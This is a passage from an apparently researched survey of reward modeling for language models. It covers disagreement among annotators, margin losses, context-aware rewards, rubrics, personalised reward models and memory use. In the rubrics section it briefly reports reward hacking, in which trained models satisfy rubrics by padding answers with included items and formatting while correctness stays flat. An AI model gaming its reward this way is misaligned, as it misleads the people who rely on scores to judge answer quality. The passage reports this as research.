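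### One standard to inspect

A developer has far fewer judgments to check for faults with one reward model than with a separate score for each user. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning on Arena by 31 percentage points, often because visitors had chosen a toxic alternative. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46%, where guessing would score 25%, and its performance on other skills held up.

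A single standard also treats people alike in one important sense, because it applies the same rules to everyone who sends the same prompt. The assistant doesn't simplify the physics for one person because it has guessed something from their spelling. But the same rules can serve people very unequally, as they did the beginners and experts in the worked example.

### A less confident score

A developer can also keep the single score and try to make it reflect disagreement. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposed an early version of this repair. For each training pair they had a language model, Llama 3 70B, vote ten times on which answer was better, as a substitute for ten annotators. If k of n votes go to the first answer, the margin is

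m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

A 10-0 vote gives a margin of 1, a 6-4 vote gives 0.2, and an even split gives 0. Training then subtracts the margin from the gap between the scores:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

With a larger margin, the scores must be further apart to reach the same loss, so training separates uncontroversial pairs more than contested ones. In the paper's illustration, the predicted chance that people prefer "fall" to "summer" as the best season drops from 85% to 62%, while the prediction for Paris over London as the capital of France stays at 99%.

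The formula doesn't guarantee such a drop. If one answer gets 60% of the human labels, the ordinary loss is lowest at a score gap of 0.41, and a margin of 0.2 raises this to 0.45. If it gets 90%, a margin of 0.8 raises the best gap from 2.2 to 2.9. The margin widens both gaps, so the gap for contested pairs shrinks only relative to the gap for uncontroversial ones.

To test the method, Padmakumar and colleagues took 25 pairs from each of six datasets. Three annotators sorted the 150 pairs by whether the prompt had one correct answer or several, and estimated how many people in ten would prefer each answer. The researchers compared the average estimate with a reward model's predictions:

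| Prompts | Pairs | Correlation without margin | Correlation with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

These subsets are small, so the correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the true value could be between 0.43 and 0.69 for the correlation of 0.57 (106 pairs), and between 0.66 and 0.89 for the correlation of 0.80 (44 pairs). The difference between the two kinds of prompt is probably real, but it partly reflects the mix of datasets, because prompts with several correct answers came more often from datasets that the reward model had not trained on. On only the datasets it had trained on, the correlations without the margin were 0.69 and 0.84.

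The improvement from the margin is less certain. It was largest on about 40 pairs from unfamiliar datasets that had several correct answers, where the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.38. The correlation fell slightly on two of the six datasets. The benchmark was also based on three people's guesses about a population, and there was no vote by that population to check them against. Padmakumar and colleagues add that the evidence on whether language models can imitate the range of human opinion is mixed, and that synthetic votes may misrepresent some groups.

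Later papers look for better ways to set the margin. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) varies it for role-play dialogue, where quality is especially subjective. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) identifies the stronger of two preferences, then uses the score gap of the weaker one as the margin for the stronger one.

Other researchers replace the single score with a distribution of possible scores. Comparisons alone do not determine how wide that distribution should be, so *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse quality labels such as good, normal and bad. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) allows a distribution of any shape, including one with separate peaks for people who judge an answer differently. When compared with repeated human ratings, the predicted distributions had more separate peaks where annotators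 disagreed more. For ordinary RLHF, however, the method averages the distribution into one number.

A single score can also learn to treat several answers as about equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, by more than the correct answers' scores differ from each other. Leading models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100. But any reader would accept "red" or "green", so these prompts don't test cases like the explanations of the cat, where a beginner and an expert would rate each answer differently.

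### What a calibrated 60% leaves out

Even if one of these repairs worked perfectly, and the reward model predicted a 60-40 split whenever people divided that way, ordinary RLHF could still amplify the split until the assistant gave nearly everyone the majority's answer.

The prediction also doesn't identify which readers make up the 60%. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, derive how much this omission costs. In their model, each person holds one of several beliefs, and the belief determines how likely they are to make each choice. Predicting choices from the pooled shares alone then costs exactly

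I(choice; belief)

per choice, on average. This quantity, the mutual information, measures how much knowing a person's belief reduces the uncertainty about their choice. If every reader is equally torn between the plain and technical answers, 60-40, the cost is zero. If 60% are beginners who always choose the plain answer and 40% are experts who always choose the technical one, the cost is 0.97 bits, which is all the uncertainty there was. The pooled prediction is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

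A score is also always calibrated to a particular group of people. When a prompt names no reader, annotators have to imagine one. Padmakumar and colleagues asked annotators what ten people would prefer, so the annotators had to decide which ten to imagine. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, so a score calibrated to one group can be wrong for another.

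The same thing can happen with expertise. Suppose 60% of the annotators in the worked example were experts, while 60% of the readers were still beginners. Pooled training would rank the technical answer first, and at a beta of 0.1 the assistant would give it about 93% of the time. Average usefulness would fall to 0.43, below the untrained assistant's 0.63. Collecting more labels from the same mix of annotators would not raise it.

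## The case for stating the context before comparing

Defenders of pooling leave it to users to say who they are. A second view is that developers should specify a reader or purpose in each training comparison before showing it to annotators. Instead of "Which explanation of Schrödinger's cat is better?", they would ask "Which explanation is better for a twelve-year-old who has never studied physics?" This should remove much of the disagreement among annotators.

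*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) was the first full technical statement of this view. Pitis and colleagues start from the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgments, which are supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which are not. Preferring a true explanation to a false one is close to basic, but preferring a plain explanation to a technical one is non-basic, because a different reader would reverse it. Pitis and colleagues think that many comparisons, perhaps most, require non-basic judgments, and that this is one reason annotators agree only about 65% of the time. In their example, two answers explain why the sky is blue. The instruction "Be scientific" favours the one that begins with light from the sun, and "Explain like I'm five" favours the one that begins by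 imagining a flashlight.

### How much disagreement context removes

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether context makes people agree, measuring agreement as the share of judgments that match the majority. GPT-4o classified 3,580 prompts from five common test sets and labelled 76% of them open-ended. For each prompt that needed more context, language models wrote up to ten follow-up questions with answers, about details such as the user's expertise in biology or the length they wanted. Three people then judged each pair of responses, seeing either the prompt alone or the prompt with the follow-up answers.

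| Assistants compared | No context | Judges see context | Judges and assistants see context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Every figure rose, but with 100 prompts per row only the increase from 66.0% to 74.7% was statistically significant. The measure also makes agreement look higher than it is, because three people choosing at random among the first answer, the second and a tie would score 63%, and more if they seldom chose the tie. Most of the disagreement therefore remained. Language models acting as judges gained more, between about 3 and 11 points, perhaps because they check each stated requirement more systematically than people do.

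Context changed which assistant won. Without it, judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the judges and the assistants had the context, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. Judges also declared more ties in that condition, which Malaviya and colleagues attributed to both answers fitting the context well enough. Some of the remaining disagreement may therefore come from judges choosing between two acceptable answers.

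### Misjudging the answers and misjudging the reader

Stating the context splits a reward model's task into working out which context applies and judging the answers within it. Pitis and colleagues show that the errors in these two steps bound the total error.

Suppose a prompt can come from several contexts, and write z for any one of them. Let p(z) be the actual share of requests that come from z, and q(z) the model's estimate of that share. Let D(z) be how much more useful the first answer is than the second in context z, and E(z) the model's estimate of that gap. Averaging over contexts gives

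true gap = Σ p(z) × D(z)

estimated gap = Σ q(z) × E(z)

To compare them, subtract the second from the first, then add and subtract Σ p(z) × E(z). The terms regroup as

true gap − estimated gap = Σ p(z) × [D(z) − E(z)] + Σ E(z) × [p(z) − q(z)]

A sum can never be larger in size than the sizes of its parts added together, so

size of error ≤ Σ p(z) × |D(z) − E(z)| + Σ |E(z)| × |p(z) − q(z)|

The first sum measures the model's error in rating the answers in a given context. The second measures its error in identifying which contexts apply, and gives more weight to mistakes where the model rates the answers very differently.

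In the worked example, the plain explanation is worth 1 more than the technical one to a beginner and 1 less to an expert, and 60% of readers are beginners, so the true average gap is 0.2. Suppose a reward model estimates the two gaps as 0.9 and −0.7 and the share of beginners as 80%. Its estimate of the average gap is then 0.58, an error of 0.38. The first sum, which covers errors in the gaps, is 0.18, and the second, which covers errors in the shares of readers, is 0.32, so the bound on the error is 0.50.

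The split matters more when there is one real reader. If an expert asks and the model assumes a beginner, it estimates a gap of 0.9 when the true gap is −1. The error is 1.9, of which 0.3 comes from misjudging the answers for an expert and 1.6 from assuming the wrong reader. The label "for an expert" removes the 1.6. If one explanation were true and the other false, both readers would make much the same choice, and mistaking one reader for the other would add little error.

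The bound follows from arithmetic alone and does not guarantee that stating a context reduces the total error. With no context, all the error comes from judging the answers. With a context such as "The preferred answer is A", judging is trivial, but finding the right context is as hard as finding the right answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes.

Even when a label names the reader, it doesn't show how strongly that reader prefers the chosen answer. A developer needs to know this to pick the best single answer for a prompt that names no reader. Pitis and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that people's choices vary randomly in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes.

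### Choices that reverse with the context

The approach only works if reward models use the context. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of over 20,000 items arranged in pairs. Both items in a pair contain the same prompt and the same two answers, but the context differs in a way that reverses the correct choice, so a model that ignores the context scores 50%.

One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers nutrition and history, and the second covers the effect on the pizza trade. In one version of the dataset, the context is a criterion, such as considering the economic impact. In the other, it is a scenario that implies the criterion, such as a student preparing for a business studies competition.

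GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criteria, scenarios and answers, then filtered out items that failed a list of requirements. The researchers checked 100 items from each version without seeing the labels, and agreed with the labels on 97% of the criteria items and 95% of the scenario items. They designed the dataset to be easy for anyone who reads the context. They also told GPT-4 Turbo to avoid direct opposites and criteria such as "simplicity" or "level of detail", so the dataset largely leaves out the contrast between a beginner's explanation and an expert's.

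| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 52% | 93% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| The same 7B model after fine-tuning | 51% | 98% | 96% |

The fine-tuned model learned from about 34,000 comparisons, about 20,000 of them from the same dataset's training portion. Its scores therefore show that a small model can learn to use this kind of context, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would use context written by someone else.

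Some models also failed to follow instructions that conflicted with their usual ratings. Pitis and colleagues told the models that they were playing a game of nonsense and should rate answers at random, which should have reduced agreement with the original labels to 50%. One reward model, UltraRM, still agreed with 72% of visitors' choices on Chatbot Arena, and another, Prometheus-2, agreed with 88% of the labels in a second dataset. GPT-4 Turbo followed the instruction, with agreement of 50% and 49% on the two datasets, and the fine-tuned model came close, at 54% on both.

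### System prompts and profiles

Writing a new context for every comparison is laborious, so a developer may prefer one that covers many prompts. Most assistants already accept a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation and can describe the reader. For example, the system prompt in *ExPerT* (2026) places the user on a scale from novice to expert, describes what each level implies, and instructs the assistant never to mention the level in its answer.

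Developers can also train assistants on such instructions. A 2024 dataset by Lee and colleagues pairs the same request with several system prompts. An assistant that learns from it has to use the system prompt, because the request alone doesn't determine the answer. Pitis and colleagues turned this dataset into 918 comparisons. Their model chose correctly in 68% of them before fine-tuning and 79% after, although it had not trained on that data. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) builds its 10,000 training pairs more simply. GPT-4o mini wrote the chosen answer in each pair with a description of a persona, and the rejected answer without it.

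To see how far a single description could stretch, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo create five user profiles and choose between the answers to 1,000 test prompts as each user would. Their fine-tuned model then tried to predict those choices:

| What the model was given | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| No profile | 53% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 64% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 70% |
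| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76% |
| True profile | 80% |

The model's default preferences suited some users much better than others, which the average doesn't show. With no profile, agreement was 78% for one user and 31% for another. A profile inferred from 32 choices raised the second user's figure to 76%. However, GPT-4 Turbo played all five users, so no person made any of these choices. A broad profile was also less informative than a context written for the prompt, since the same model reached 96% with scenarios and 98% with criteria.

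### How current reward models use context

Some newer reward models take written standards as input. *RewardAnything* (2025) trains a reward model to score answers against any principle stated in ordinary language, and *RLBFF* (2025) turns human feedback into yes-or-no judgments on named principles, such as whether an answer avoids repetition.

Recent tests suggest that the form of the context still matters a great deal. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions from real users, each with criteria for what that user wanted. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. Without any information about the user, the best model tested, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer at most 76% of the time. Adding the user's past questions made reward models less accurate, because they had to work out what those questions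 implied. Using a separate model to turn the past questions into criteria first restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above its original level.

When the models were given the user's actual criteria, their accuracy was nearly perfect. This is unsurprising because Gemini 3 Flash had written the answers to satisfy or violate those criteria, but it still fits the pattern of 2024, when models used an explicit criterion far better than a description from which they had to derive one. The 76% may overstate how well the models guess what users want. Human raters scored the rejected answers somewhat lower for general helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones), so a model could sometimes choose correctly without knowing anything about the user.

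A user's past choices are even harder for reward models to use. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave reward models examples of which answers a user had chosen, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. The examples now described someone with opposite tastes, yet the models kept 86% of their initially correct predictions.

### Rubrics as written context

Rubrics, which are checklists that can replace comparisons in open-ended tasks, apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes criteria that come from people, models or both.

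*Rubrics as Rewards* has a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, usually after reading a reference answer. The model marks each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. There are two ways to turn them into a reward. In the first, a judge marks every criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

Σ (weight × met) / Σ weight

with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the second, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The second worked better overall, while the first makes it easier to see why an answer scored as it did.

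The paper's clearest experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. For each prompt the model wrote 16 answers for a judge to score. The researchers then tested the trained models on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts:

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating with no rubric | 23.9% |
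| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

HealthBench grades answers with checklists, which favours a model trained on checklists. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test without that bias, training on checklists beat training on plain ratings by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. Medicine and science also have more settled standards than storytelling or conversation, which the paper leaves to future work.

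### Who sets the level of difficulty

A rubric can decide between a beginner's answer and an expert's without mentioning either. Here is an invented one for "Explain Schrödinger's cat":

| Criterion | Weight | Plain | Layered | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the unobserved cat seems both alive and dead | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says that Schrödinger meant to show how odd this is | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
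| Explains how the surroundings suppress interference | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids claiming that he harmed a real cat | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.79** | **1.00** | **0.79** |

The plain and technical answers tie. If "Uses no equations" is added as an important criterion, the plain answer scores 0.83 and the technical one 0.65. Replacing that criterion with "Writes out the joint quantum state" swaps the scores, so the person who writes the criterion also decides which reader the answers are judged for.

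In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the instructions for writing rubrics include the question and the reference answer but don't specify a reader. A rubric based on a physicist's explanation will therefore tend to reward what physicists include. Developers can also learn rubrics from human comparisons, but then the reader is again unspecified. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does this with 5,651 comparisons of research reports, each judged by three experts. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, and they agreed less on the arts and daily life than on law. The learned rubrics predicted 66% of choices on new pairs of reports.

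The level can instead be an explicit setting. *PrefDisco* (2025) records how complex each user wants the terminology to be, from 1 to 5, and rewrites the scoring scale to match. For a user at level 2, plain words get the top score and heavy jargon the lowest. *iRULER* (2026) lets people write their own criteria for feedback on their writing. Participants often discovered what they wanted only after seeing the criteria applied to real text, and then revised them, so a rubric written once in advance may not capture even its author's taste.

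A fixed rubric used for everyone could bring back a single style. The crudest version applies the same four criteria to every prompt: correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness. It did worse than prompt-specific rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* because it missed what particular prompts required. But prompt-specific rubrics can have biases in common too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that most of the reward was for including things, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. During training, the share of these criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share they met of the criteria for correctness and for leaving things out fell slightly, from 52% to 50%. Long, heavily formatted answers are an easy way to meet many of the criteria for including things. The invented rubric above also favors inclusion,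 since the layered answer gets full marks partly because it includes everything.

Model-written rubrics seem especially prone to this. *RubricBench* (2026) judged 17.9% of their criteria to be barely necessary, a significantly larger share than in human rubrics. In *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), rubrics written by a single model without reference material had a vocabulary 35% less varied than that of human rubrics. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) found that when a worse answer was longer or better formatted, judges using rubrics chose it more often, especially in ordinary chat.

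*EvoRubric* (2026) adds a checking step, which cut unsupported demands about style from 5.2% of rubric criteria to 1.3%, though these percentages represent only 10 criteria in one set and 2 in another. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria during training once every answer meets them, since they no longer separate good answers from bad. Neither method specifies an audience, so even a rubric with no unnecessary criteria trains the assistant toward one level of difficulty unless the developer writes a different rubric for each audience.

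### Costly, incomplete and often invented

The most practical objection is the amount of work required. HealthBench needed 262 physicians to write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, has 75,000 physician-curated criteria for 2,500 cases, or 30 per case. A binary label takes one click. Supporters can answer that one system prompt or profile serves thousands of prompts, and that in *Rubrics as Rewards* a model given a reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians'. But someone has to supply the reference answers, and without them the score fell by four points.

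No description of the context is complete. For *BenchPreS* (2026), three annotators judged whether an assistant should apply a user's known preference in a particular setting, such as a formal letter. Even with both stated, they disagreed over cases like an unusual format that some found readable and others improper. *BenchPreS* kept only the unanimous cases, so its dataset makes context look more decisive than it was. Clearer wording may not help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made model judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

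Some of the disagreement is also within each person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same answers again after three days and preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. Their expertise and purposes are unlikely to have changed much in that time. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, but even at 79%, people would choose differently about a fifth of the time, and no description of the reader would settle those choices.

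The most serious weakness in the evidence is that models invented most of the contexts. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, people found about 76% of the follow-up questions important and 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic, so the contexts are plausible, but they may not describe anyone who sent the prompt. Pitis and colleagues came closest to testing how much this matters, using 1,000 real choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena. Their fine-tuned model predicted 77.2% of the choices with no context and 78.1% with a context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and the two answers. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the visitor had picked, the context it wrote raised the figure to 90.9%. Such a context can reveal the visitor's choice, so 90.9% overstates what an accurate description would achieve. The 0.9-point gain from the first kind of context is the fairer measure of what a guess adds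 when nobody has asked the visitor.

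## The case for learning who is asking

That guess relied on a single prompt and two answers. An assistant that has dealt with someone before also has evidence of which answers they preferred, what they wrote next, and how they replied to questions. A third view is that developers should use this evidence to model the differences between people, since users rarely describe themselves. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two people asking how best to treat lower back pain. A physical therapist wants anatomical detail and treatment protocols, while a patient wants simple steps in plain language. Neither says which they are, and the best answer for one hinders the other.

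### How accurate a guess has to be

Suppose an assistant in the worked example guesses each reader's level, then sends the plain answer to presumed beginners and the technical one to presumed experts. A correct guess produces an answer worth 1 and a wrong guess one worth 0, so average usefulness equals the accuracy of the guesses. The pooled assistant averaged 0.62, so guessing beats it if more than 62% of the guesses are right. But an assistant that always sends the layered answer averages 0.9, so guessing does better than that only if it is right more than 90% of the time.

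The threshold is high because the layered answer is worth so much to each reader. If it were worth only 0.7, the threshold would be 70%.

The assistant also does not have to guess every time. If the reader is a beginner with probability p, the plain answer is worth p on average and the technical one 1 − p, while the layered answer is worth 0.9 to either reader. The assistant should therefore send the plain answer when p is above 0.9, the technical one when p is below 0.1, and the layered one in between. Suppose it is 98% sure which type of reader it has for half its readers and 52% sure for the rest, and these probabilities are accurate. Guessing for everyone yields an average of 0.75. Guessing for the first half and sending the rest the layered answer yields 0.94.

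A few past choices could be enough to pass the threshold. Suppose beginners pick the plainer of two answers 70% of the time, experts pick the more technical one 70% of the time, and each choice is independent. Since 60% of readers are beginners, three plain choices in a row raise the probability that the reader is a beginner to 95%. Three technical choices raise the probability that the reader is an expert to only 89%, and it takes a fourth to reach 95% because experts are the smaller group.

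### A reward model with a variable for the user

Siththaranjan and colleagues' 2023 method could estimate how widely people's judgments of an answer varied, but not how a particular person would judge it. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) added a variable z for the user, so that the score r(x, y, z) depends on the prompt x, the answer y and the user. One network estimates z from a few of the user's earlier choices, and a second scores answers given z. The developer needs to know which choices came from the same person, but the user supplies no personal details.

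Training can fail in a way that leaves the second network ignoring z. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reversed all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. When training had failed, the first network gave both users the same z, and the second had become an ordinary pooled reward model. This happened on varied prompts, but the method could separate the types of user on a simple dataset about pets. To fix the problem, Kim and Kim train the first network to give opposite users opposite values of z.

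Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use a simpler structure. They write user i's reward as a weighted sum of J base reward functions that all users share:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 × φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ × φ_J(x, y)

Each φ scores the answer in one respect, and each λ is the weight this user gives it. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts the user's choices from these rewards.

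The worked example needs only two base functions, one for usefulness to a beginner and one for usefulness to an expert. A beginner's weights are 1 and 0, and an expert's are 0 and 1. For a reader halfway between them, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the reward is 0.5 for the plain answer, 0.9 for the layered one and 0.5 for the technical one. The model can therefore serve people who fit neither type.

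In practice nobody writes the base functions by hand. The method works as follows:

1. Many people judge the same pairs of answers, and the developer records who made each choice. This gives a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair.
2. Training finds the base functions and weights that best predict the table. It starts from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the few patterns that account for most of a table, because random starting points gave unstable results.
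3. For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and only the weights change. Fitting them is an ordinary logistic regression on that user's choices.
4. The system picks each new pair to be the one whose outcome it is least sure of. With pairs chosen this way, 15 choices were as informative as more than 40 on random pairs.
5. The assistant favours answers that score well under the user's weights, without any retraining.

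Shenfeld and colleagues tried this on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the person's weights. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of that answer adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). But nobody saw answers adapted to a different person's weights, so some of the gain may come from changes that most people would like.

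Another of their experiments compared learned weights with instructions that PRISM's participants had written for how an assistant should treat them. Answers that followed those instructions beat unpersonalised ones 62% of the time, while answers based on five choices won 77%. A language model judged the answers in the participants' place, so this is weak evidence that an assistant can learn more from people's choices than from their own descriptions.

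### Whether real choices contain the signal

A formatting error can easily make such methods appear to work, as a correction published in November 2026 shows. *LoRe* (2025) used a similar weighted sum and reported better predictions than earlier methods for both familiar and new users. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that *LoRe*'s released code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. Once they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model that *LoRe* had started from.

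Eldagla and colleagues then split each user's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal part. They tested this on 200 participants in the Community Alignment preference dataset, who made a median of 225 choices each. Removing every personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For 60 new users, personal weights never beat the shared ones, and were 1.2 points less accurate when learned from only five choices. They also found no benefit from personal weights on PRISM, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that information about individuals barely improved predictions on that dataset.

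The method can detect strong enough differences. When the researchers planted two groups with opposite tastes in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that it could have missed preferences that are weaker or take another form. Preferences that depend on expertise might be among these, because a person's expertise varies by subject. A physicist may want equations about atoms and plain words about tax law, and a model with at most 20 shared directions may represent that poorly.

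A reward model can also read a user's past choices as text. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues showed that most predictions stay the same when those choices are reversed. Adding the choices raised training accuracy from 48% to 97% in one case, so the models were using them somehow, and Wang and colleagues suspect that they relied on shortcuts such as the topics of earlier questions. Their alternative uses each choice to update a small set of temporary weights, and it was up to 5.85 points more accurate than the best previous methods. On the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, reward models built or adapted for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%, lower than Gemini 3 Flash did when given no information about the user. But that benchmark has only one question per user, so these models had little to learn from.

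### Learning from the next message

People who dislike an answer often say so. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn such follow-up messages into a training signal without asking anyone to compare answers. After the user replies, the model reads the reply and recalculates how likely each word of its original answer would have been had it known what the user was going to say:

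signal for a word = log(probability given the reply / probability without it)

Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and words with a negative signal less likely. Suppose a reader receives the technical account of Schrödinger's cat and writes back, "I've never studied physics. What is a joint state?" Given this reply, the model rates the equations in its answer as less likely than it did before, so it learns to use fewer of them. If the reader instead changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing.

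The researchers first trained a single model on about 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of instruction following. But training one model on everybody's replies pools them again, and to fit one person, the model has to learn from that person alone.

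They tested this with a simulated reader who wanted summaries to be concise, casual and friendly to beginners. After 50 exchanges, the adapted model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. When the researchers reversed the reader's tastes after 250 exchanges, the model's summaries soon changed to match. Qwen3-8B both played the reader and judged the summaries, so its replies were probably clearer and more consistent than a person's would be.

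Some readers never reply. Of about 20,000 conversations in the curated part of WildChat that the researchers used, around 6,000 ended after the first answer and contributed nothing. Without a reply, a beginner who gave up at the first equation looks the same as an expert who got what they wanted. Even readers who do reply have already received the wrong answer once.

### Questions that reveal preferences

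An assistant could avoid that first failure by asking. Bose and colleagues' system, CAPE, begins by learning from many complete preference profiles which preferences go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often also value worked examples. It represents a new user by a hidden variable z and updates its beliefs after every reply:

P(z | all replies) ∝ P(latest reply | question, z) × P(z | earlier replies)

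CAPE picks the next question that should remove the most uncertainty about the user's preferences. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and GPT-4.1 writes an answer to match.

The tests used simulated users who each cared about, on average, two to four of the 15 criteria that CAPE could ask about. In the table, 0 means an answer written with no information about the user's preferences, and 100 means one written from the user's true profile.

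| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask useful questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Questioner trained by reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

CAPE did best everywhere, but after five questions it scored only about 5 points higher on average than asking nothing and assuming typical preferences. The assumption of typical preferences is a pooled standard, and it did well here, although it was based on complete profiles, which contain much more information than binary labels.

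A system meant to personalise can itself settle into one style, as the questioner trained by reinforcement learning did. On one medical problem, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. None of the eight cared about any of these. Most replies expressed no strong preference, but the questioner kept to the same sequence. Its training rewarded only the final answer, which gave no signal about which questions had helped, so it settled on a sequence that worked tolerably well on average. When two users gave different replies to the same question, CAPE changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for this questioner.

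Questions also take up the reader's time. In the worked example, asking "How much physics have you studied?" could raise usefulness from 0.9, for the layered answer, to 1, so it is worthwhile only if the burden of answering is less than 0.1 on the same scale. Badly chosen questions can also make answers worse. Bose and colleagues cite a result from *PrefDisco* that 29% of leading models' attempts to ask about preferences produced answers that fitted the user worse than a generic one.

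### When to leave a memory unused

Many assistants now store facts about their users and use those facts in later conversations. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person.

| Instruction to the assistant | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
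|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly helps | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use memory where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

The result also depended on which model wrote the answers. Under the middle instruction, people preferred the version with memory more often for Claude Opus 5 (48% to 37%) and GPT-5.2 (44% to 35%), but less often for Gemini 3.1 Pro (31% to 60%). The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so these figures don't show how memory affects everyday answers.

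People tended to prefer the version with memory when the stored facts were relevant to the question and justified what the answer assumed about them. They disliked answers that presumed more about them than the question established. Length and headings affected their preferences more than any of these factors. Where people had a clear preference, they chose the memory version 45% of the time, while two automatic judges, GPT-5.2 and a standard reward model, chose it 67% and 81% of the time. Training an assistant on such judges would teach it to bring up personal details too often.

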